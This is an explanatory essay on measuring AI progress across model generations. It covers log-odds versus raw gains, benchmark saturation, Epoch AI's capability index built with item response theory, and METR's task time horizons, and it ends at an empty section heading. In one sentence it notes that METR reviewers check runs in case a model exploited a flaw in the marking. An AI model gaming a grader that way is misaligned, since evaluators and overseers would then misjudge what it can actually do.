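# Measuring improvement from one AI model generation to the next, on absolute and relative scales

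## What it means for one model to improve on another

AI developers release new models several times a year, and with nearly every release they publish a table of test results for the new model and its predecessor. Measuring improvement means using these tables to estimate how much more capable the new model is and, over several releases, how fast capability is growing. Forecasters rely on such estimates, and in 2026 some developers and evaluators also used them in safety decisions.

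Comparisons between models start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. One example is *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. For each problem, the model reasons, runs Python code and submits a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

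Scores also depend on test conditions. In data that Epoch AI published, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, when it answered without extended reasoning. The same model scored 78% when it could first reason for up to 32,000 tokens (fragments of words).

A model generation is one release in a developer's line of models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the generation after GPT-5.6 Sol. Version numbers have no fixed meaning. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, OpenAI released models numbered 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, so the size of a gain "per generation" depends partly on how often the company releases models.

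Level is how capable a model is at one moment, on a stated scale. Growth is the change in level between two models or two dates, and a growth rate is growth per unit of time. A model can have a higher level on one test but show more growth on another. In the launch table of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, up 1.4 points from GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored only 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which consists of scientific work at a computer's command line, but that was up 42.2 points from Sol's 22.4%.

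### Absolute and relative measures

An absolute measure compares a model's performance with a fixed standard or scores it on fixed tasks, regardless of how others perform. A relative measure compares the model's results with those of a reference population, which may be a group of people, current models, or earlier models. Percentiles, ranks and Elo ratings (which depend on the outcomes of head-to-head comparisons) are relative.

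Education researchers have argued over this distinction for decades, under the names criterion-referenced (absolute) and norm-referenced (relative) measurement. The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the idea of criterion-referenced measurement in his 1963 article *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes*. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, an essay by the testing specialist W. James Popham, traces how Glaser came to it. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees and compared each one with earlier trainees, which worked well because the scores spread out and the air force had few places to fill. He later worked on programmed instruction, a method of teaching in small steps whose designers revised the material until almost every student learned it. Teachers learned nothing from comparing one near-perfect score with another, so Glaser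 proposed comparing the student with the material instead.

Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. On an absolute interpretation, a student who spells 90% of the test words correctly has mastered about 90% of the list. On a relative interpretation, the same student might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how everyone else did. Popham insists in an essay for ASCD that "absolute" and "relative" describe the interpretation rather than the test, and one test can support both interpretations.

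Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran GPT-6 Astra on a set of multi-week office projects. It reported a gain of about 90 Elo points over the previous generation and a higher score on its marking rubric. Readers can use the Elo figure to tell whether the new model beats the old one, but not how much of a project it completes correctly.

Both kinds of measure have weaknesses. A relative measure can stay the same while every model improves, and it can fall for a model that has not changed. It also depends on the test. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra ranked first of five models on FrontierMath Tier 4 and last of four on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-level questions. An absolute measure needs a test that represents a well-defined body of material. The spelling score applies beyond the test because the test words represent a known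 list, but few AI benchmarks have such a list. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of a few dozen problems, and nobody has defined the larger set of research problems they are meant to represent.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The type of scale determines which arithmetic on scores is meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only an order. For example, finishing places in a race show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not whether the gap was a second or a minute. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero is only a convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too, and we can say that a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre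 one.

As a count of correct answers, a benchmark score is on a ratio scale, since forty correct answers are twice as many as twenty. As a measure of capability, it can safely be treated only as ordinal unless there is reason to think that each additional correct answer represents the same amount of capability. Claims about the pace of progress need such a reason, because saying that models gained more this year than last year compares two differences, and differences are comparable only on a scale that is at least interval. The scale doesn't need a true zero, because moving the zero doesn't change the ratio of one year's gain to another's.

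### One set of scores, four answers

Suppose three successive generations of a model score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same test. The table gives three ways to express the gains.

| Generation | Score | Raw gain | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds | Error rate | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | – | 0.00 | – | 50% | – |
| Second | 73% | 23 points | 0.99 | 0.99 | 27% | 46% |
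| Third | 88% | 15 points | 1.99 | 1.00 | 12% | 56% |

In raw points progress is slowing, from 23 to 15.

The log-odds of a score *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the ratio of successes to failures. The first generation succeeds once for every failure, its successor 2.7 times and the third 7.3 times. Each step multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which adds about 1 to the log-odds, so progress is steady on this scale. Statisticians like this transformation because it has no ceiling, whereas a score cannot pass 100%.

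The error rate falls by 46% and then by 56%, so by this measure progress is speeding up. Counting errors is a natural approach, and image recognition researchers used it for years. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recalls that the best system in the 2010 ImageNet contest misclassified 28.2% of the pictures, and that by 2015 the best system made fewer errors than the stronger of two human annotators, who got 5.1% wrong. Accuracy rose by about 23 points, while errors fell by more than four-fifths. For anyone who has to find and fix the mistakes, the fall in errors is probably the better description.

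If every rival model made the same gains over the same period, the model's rank would not change, and it would show no progress on that relative measure.

All four answers are correct arithmetic on the same three scores, so the scores alone are not enough to choose between them. A buyer comparing models may care only about rank. Extrapolating the trend is harder, because "slowing", "steady" and "quickening" lead to quite different forecasts, and choosing one means making a claim about what the scale measures.

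### Floors and ceilings

The example began at 50%, in the middle of the test's range. If we extend it in both directions, still adding 1 to the log-odds with each generation, the scores are roughly 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, and 98%. The raw gains grow from 3 points to 23 and then shrink back to 3, even though the pace in log-odds is constant. The first few generations alone would look like an acceleration, and the last few like a plateau.

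This distortion is called a floor effect when a test is so hard that models of different ability all score close to zero, and saturation when the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The same model can show both effects on different tests. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on the mock AIME. Both scores make it hard to distinguish GPT-4 from a somewhat better or worse model.

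Epoch AI estimates that AI models now typically go from the bottom of a test's scoring range to the top within one to three years. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's researchers were elated in 2021 when a model scored 55% on grade-school math problems, compared with 60% for children aged nine to twelve.

FrontierMath Tier 4 made this transition in fourteen months. Epoch AI released it in July 2025 as 50 problems, kept 48 of them private for scoring, and warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best score at launch was about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3%, or three problems out of 48, and listed Claude Sonnet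 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 at 0%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems (13%). GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 (31%), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 41 for scoring, so changes to the test may explain part of any rise between scores from before and after that date. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the revised version and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

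OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which is a reason for some caution. In the one direct check, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, solving 25% of them compared with 55% of the others, though Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant.

Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch counts a problem as solved if any model has solved it in any attempt, so Astra could complete the list and still miss a problem in its own scored run. The test still separated Astra from Claude Fable 5.1 (87.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (73.2%), but a successor to Astra can gain at most one problem, or 2.4 points, however much more capable it is. GPQA Diamond is a clearer case of saturation, with six models from three developers scoring between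 92.6% and 96.0%.

When so few failures remain, a single problem can also change the measured gain substantially. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.6 points on Tier 4 and 42.2 points on Terminal-Bench Science. In log-odds, the Tier 4 gain is larger, at 2.1 against 1.8. But if Astra had missed two Tier 4 problems instead of one, that gain would have been 1.4, and if it had missed none, the gain would have been infinite. Differences of one problem are common. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 90.2% in 量子位's account and 87.8% in OpenAI's table, a difference of one problem out of 41.

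### Why evaluators need longer scales

The obvious remedy is a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced one in September 2026, with 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With such a test, unlike a company's announcement of a famous result, everyone knows what was attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", since developers rarely disclose their failures. Their benchmark gives every model the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem.

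GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models scored 0%, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, which had each solved more than four-fifths of Tier 4. The new test can register large future gains, but it cannot yet rank the models below the leader. Astra's score also depends heavily on the budget. It solved five of the problems at least once when given further attempts outside the benchmark's rules, which raised the total cost from roughly $20,000 for the official run to over $220,000.

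A harder test may also measure a slightly different ability. For example, a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model resolved, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. In a May 2026 newsletter summarised in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argued that designers of new reasoning tests must now give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, or human experts who still outperform the models.

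Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that each saturated benchmark is replaced by a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old one's, so no single benchmark can show a long trend. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 97.6% on one test and 3% on another in the same month. To follow growth over many generations, evaluators need a scale that covers a wider range of ability than any single test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one such scale. The evaluation nonprofit METR instead expresses a model's level as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a stated probability.

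The first question this raises is how to build a scale that stays useful longer than its individual tests, place models on it, and estimate a growth rate that reflects the models more than the choice of scale. The second is what a measured rate is useful for, and in particular whether a faster rise in capability gives developers and evaluators a valid reason to act differently on safety.

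## Building one scale from many benchmarks

Exam boards often have to compare students who sat different papers. They usually do this with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, adapts IRT by treating AI models as the test-takers and whole benchmarks as the questions.

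The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI developed it with two researchers from Google DeepMind, which funded the work. The method uses existing scores, so it costs almost nothing to run, and it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

### The formula

Each model *m* has one number for its capability, C_m. Each benchmark *b* has two numbers, a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

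score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the difference is zero and the predicted score is 50%. A model far above the difficulty scores close to 100%, and a model far below it scores close to 0%. A graph of score against capability is therefore an S-curve with a steep middle and flat ends, which correspond to saturation at the top and the floor effect at the bottom.

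Equivalently, the log-odds of the score equal α_b(C_m − D_b). On any single benchmark, capability is therefore the log-odds of the score divided by the slope, plus the difficulty. The method estimates the slopes and difficulties of all the benchmarks together, so that the results fit on one scale.

The slope measures how quickly scores rise as models improve. A benchmark whose tasks range from easy to very hard tends to have a shallow slope, because models learn to solve the tasks gradually. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the public index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close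 to its difficulty, but it is useful over a narrower range than WeirdML.

### Comparing models that share no test

Suppose test A has difficulty 0, test B has difficulty 2, and both have a slope of 1. Model X takes both tests, Y takes only B, and Z takes only A.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Y | – (predicted: 95%) | 73% | 3 |
| Z | 50% | – (predicted: 12%) | 0 |

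In practice, nobody knows the difficulties in advance. If we set A's difficulty to 0 as a starting point, we can work out B's difficulty from X's results:

1. X scores 88% on A, which is a log-odds of 2, so X has a capability of 2.
2. X scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty must equal X's capability, which is 2.
3. Y scores 73% on B, a log-odds of 1, so Y is one unit above B's difficulty, at 3.
4. Z scores 50% on A, so Z is level with A, at 0.

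Y is therefore three units ahead of Z, and the formula also predicts each model's score on the test it wasn't given. Without X, we would know only that Y is one unit above B and that Z is level with A. If B were a very easy test, with a difficulty of −3, Y would be at −2, below Z.

We also assumed in the example that B's slope is 1. Because X scored exactly 50% on B, we get the same difficulty for B whatever the slope is, but Y's position depends on the slope. Y would be at 4 with a slope of 0.5 and at 2.5 with a slope of 2. To estimate the slope as well, we need at least one more model that has taken both tests.

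Errors in X's scores also affect Y. Suppose X's developer had trained it on questions like those in A, and that X would have scored 73% on A without that training. We would then have placed X, B and Y each one unit too high, even though Y's own result was sound. When many models link each pair of tests, such errors partly cancel out, unless most developers have trained their models in the same way.

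### Fitting the formula to real scores

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the tests. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, where prompts and software tools varied between models.

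No choice of capabilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces all 1,324 scores exactly, so the researchers looked for the closest match by least squares. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty that grows with the square of the parameters (L2 regularisation, with a strength of 0.1). This takes a few seconds.

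The penalty keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. If every model scored 0% on a benchmark, for example, the fit without it would keep improving as the benchmark's estimated difficulty rose towards infinity. The penalty makes the estimate finite, but not necessarily accurate. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models are still on the flat lower part of the curve.

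To check the fit, the researchers held back some of the scores and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well as the S-curve did. The exact shape of the curve is therefore uncertain, so equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains.

The resulting order of models is plausible. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them with the gaps between familiar models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4.

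### Where the zero and the unit come from

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope, so test scores alone cannot determine where zero is or how large a unit should be. Someone has to choose both. If we add 100 to every capability and difficulty in the example, X and B both move to 102, and X still scores 50% on B. If we multiply all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and divide the slopes by 10, the predictions also stay the same.

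Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit using WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning, by fixing its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. A one-unit gain in capability therefore multiplies a model's odds of success on WinoGrande by about 2.7. The estimates changed only slightly when they repeated the fit with other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande.

For the public index, Epoch AI sets the scale with two models instead, shifting and stretching it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. If we did the same in the example, with X at 130 and Y at 150, each old unit would become 20 points. Z would be at 90, and both slopes would be 0.05.

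An ECI value is therefore meaningless on its own, as Epoch AI points out, and is only informative when compared with other values. The scores of the two anchor models are fixed, so they have no uncertainty by definition. Any uncertainty about the real gap between these two models appears in the margins of error of all the others.

### The public index today

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. For each model, Epoch AI publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval. Each benchmark now has its own noise level, so a benchmark whose scores scatter widely around the curve influences the result less. A model needs at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

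According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and adds older ones to extend the scale downwards. It excludes benchmarks that report Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

In June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points, one ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro (ProPakistani, 2026). That put it 31 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about one and a half times the distance between the two anchor models. Its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was small, equivalent to about 5 percentage points in the middle of ARC-AGI's curve and about 2 on WeirdML.

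The ECI is mostly an absolute measure, but it is partly relative because Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the performance of all the models in its data. When new results arrive, Epoch AI refits everything together, so a model's ECI score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

### One ability or several

A single capability number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI has measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

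Part of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything. Two benchmarks with results for models released over many years will therefore rank them similarly, even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon results, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmark rankings can differ more over such a short period.

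In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for patterns that a single number would not show. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then does the same for the variation that remains. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it looks like general capability.

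The next component was borderline when Burnham compared it with random data, and the others looked like noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and completing long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. When Burnham showed it to a colleague, they said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The results need some caution because Burnham had to fill in missing scores using the most similar models, which probably makes models look more alike than they are and favours a single dimension.

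Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their own fit. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers consider this weak evidence that the two developers concentrate on different skills.

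Burnham suggests two reasons why one dimension explains so much. Models may have a single underlying ability, and raising it improves performance on every task. Or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Burnham thinks Claude's profile slightly favours the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents has not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

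If a single ability underlies the benchmark scores, a model that gains 10 points on the index has probably also improved at tasks that nobody has tested. If developers have to train each ability separately, the same gain is good evidence only about the kinds of task in the index.

Ho and colleagues also tested the index against an external measure, METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data, so combining benchmarks seems to capture something broader than a typical single test. But time horizons also rise with release date, so the result could also reflect many separate abilities that happen to improve together.

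Other researchers disagree about the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog*, from an AI evaluation project, reports that a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while a study by Ilić that year found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that cover too narrow a range of abilities.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used far more detailed data, with answers to individual questions from over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They compared six possible structures of ability, including a single general ability, a separate ability for each of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, and a combination of the two. They scored each structure on how well it predicted answers not used in fitting, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.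 A single ability scored 0.90, while the combination and the six separate abilities both scored 0.95. However, the six separate abilities did not explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together.

The combination probably describes these models best, although many of them are variants of the same few base models, and the leaderboard doesn't include closed frontier models. If so, a single index captures something real but misses differences specific to each benchmark.

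Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index, so that readers can see when a model is unusually strong or weak in one of these fields. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The general index can still give a low score to a specialised model that is excellent in its own field.

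### A second scale from the same scores

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds another capability scale to measure how quickly AI prices are falling at a given level of quality. The scale uses a similar formula and 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Its ranking closely matches the ECI's (rank correlation 0.93 across 504 models), which suggests that the details of the fitting method don't much affect the order of models. The match is weaker evidence that the benchmark scores are accurate, because Zhu took them from Epoch AI's database. Zhu also says that almost any competent measure of capability would pass this check.

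Ten benchmarks connect older and newer models on Zhu's scale. Each has enough scores for models from before and after July 2024, and still distinguishes between the later ones. Model developers reported 40% of the scores on these ten themselves, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks. In a more demanding test, which was possible for nine of the ten, Zhu checked whether models from different years scored differently despite having the same estimated capability. They did on six of the nine benchmarks. Leaked test questions in newer models' training data could explain this, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

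When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks, the order of models hardly changed (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998), but the distances between models did. When Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices went from about 59% a year to about 32%. In Zhu's most cautious analysis, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

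So two scales can rank models almost identically but differ on how far apart the models are. This is a bigger problem for estimates of growth than an occasional ranking error, because growth is a distance on the scale. It affects some estimates less than others, though. The average capability of the models on sale, for example, rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in both versions.

Ho and colleagues checked their own scale for a related problem, that developers might train for the tests they publicise or publish only their best results. They estimated capabilities from nine recent benchmarks that major developers had used to publicise their models, and again from ten that the developers had never reported. Either practice would make models look more capable on the first set. The two estimates differed by 0.12 units, about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the difference was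 not statistically significant. This is some reassurance for recent benchmarks, but the comparison left out tests created before 2024, whose questions have had the most time to leak.

### What whole-benchmark scores leave out

Standard IRT uses answers to individual questions. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as σ(d(θ − z)), where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is the ECI's formula with a question in place of a benchmark.

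Question-level data make it possible to test a new model with far fewer questions. Once Truong and colleagues know how difficult each question is, they can choose the most informative next question for the model, as some computerised exams do for students. From a pool of 37,682 questions across ten benchmarks, they needed only 50 per benchmark for a reliable estimate.

Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question, and they wanted to include as many benchmarks as possible. One of several drawbacks is that a benchmark's weight depends on how its designers divide its questions. If they split it into two similar benchmarks, its questions count twice as much in the fit, even though the questions and answers are the same.

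The number of questions in a benchmark doesn't affect its weight in the paper's least-squares fit either, even though scores on smaller benchmarks are less reliable. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, has about 16,000 questions, while FrontierMath Tier 4 has a few dozen. For a model that gets half the answers right, chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU and about 8 points on a test of 41 problems. The public index partly accounts for this difference by estimating a separate noise level for each benchmark.

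Averages also hide the mix of questions. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of −3 and half have a difficulty of 3, all with a slope of 1. A model whose ability rises from −3 to −1 goes from 25% to 45%, mostly by answering more of the easy questions. From −1 to 1 it gains only another 10 points, because it already gets most of the easy questions right and still gets most of the hard ones wrong. From 1 to 3 it gains 20 points again. A single S-curve is steepest in the middle and can't reproduce this plateau, so the fit would show a steady improvement as a slowdown followed by a recovery.

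Two models with the same average may also have solved different questions. For five benchmarks with detailed logs, Zhu ranked the models by their answers to individual questions and compared this ranking with the one on the overall scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, well below the 0.93 agreement with the ECI. The correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10, so a model's overall capability barely predicted how well it solved them.

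Even with question-level data, IRT would normally still assume that, among models of equal ability, getting one question right has no bearing on getting another right. Hardy and colleagues found that this assumption fails on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where some questions remain linked even after accounting for general ability and for the separate ability on each benchmark. Overlapping questions contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so a fit that ignores the overlap will give margins of error that are too narrow.

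## Scales with a unit of their own: human task time, prediction error and bits

Epoch AI defines the unit of its index by the gap between two AI models. Other researchers have looked for a unit outside the set of models they test. METR uses the working time of human experts. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using a model's error in predicting text, and a test from October 2026 measures difficulty in bits.

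### How METR measures a time horizon

METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). From January 2026 until an update in November, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can mark. The easiest tasks take people a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the hardest take about 30 hours and that one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades.

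METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do a task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs, in case the model exploited a flaw in the marking.
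3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and α determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the ECI's formula with log *h* as capability and log *t* as difficulty, but METR takes the difficulties from human task times instead of estimating them from the models' scores. METR can therefore place a single model on its scale without testing any others.

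In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two values are enough to recover the curve. A success rate of 80% is a log-odds of 1.39, so α × ln(137/25) = 1.39, which gives an α of about 0.8. We can then calculate the predicted success rate for a task of any length.

| Human time for the task | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 hour | 2 h 17 min | 8 hours |
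|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's predicted success | 94% | 80% | 66% | 50% | 26% |

On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon is about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, the 50% horizon is far too optimistic a guide for anyone who needs a model to work without supervision.

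A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

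### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

The table shows some of METR's estimates. The first five come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which used a revised set of tasks and raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
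| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

To locate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the longest tasks, so few were left to show at what length it usually fails.

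Suppose that α is 0.8 and the set contains ten 30-hour tasks. A model with a 5.3-hour horizon would complete about two of them, one with a 12-hour horizon about three, and one with a 66-hour horizon about seven. Luck on a few tasks could make one of these models look like another. Rerunning the same tasks helps less than adding new ones, because a model often gets the same result each time.

The interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further up than down. METR has plenty of medium-length tasks, and a model with a two-hour horizon would fail many of them, so we can rule out a horizon that short. METR has very few tasks that can rule out a horizon of 50 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

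Adding more long tasks narrows the intervals. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would set aside several weeks for it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. That would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, a figure that assumes a much higher hourly rate than METR's minimum.

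METR warned about the problem repeatedly during 2026. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gave the model's result as roughly 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

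The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the new set that take a person about a working week. However, most of the human times in this set are estimates. The one-week figure is probably good evidence that Astra is well ahead of Opus 4.6, but weak evidence about how far ahead.

METR also included more open-ended work, where success is hard to define. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers judged none of them useful. Measuring a time horizon requires a clear line between success and failure, so the metric is poorly suited to such work.

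### Whose working time?

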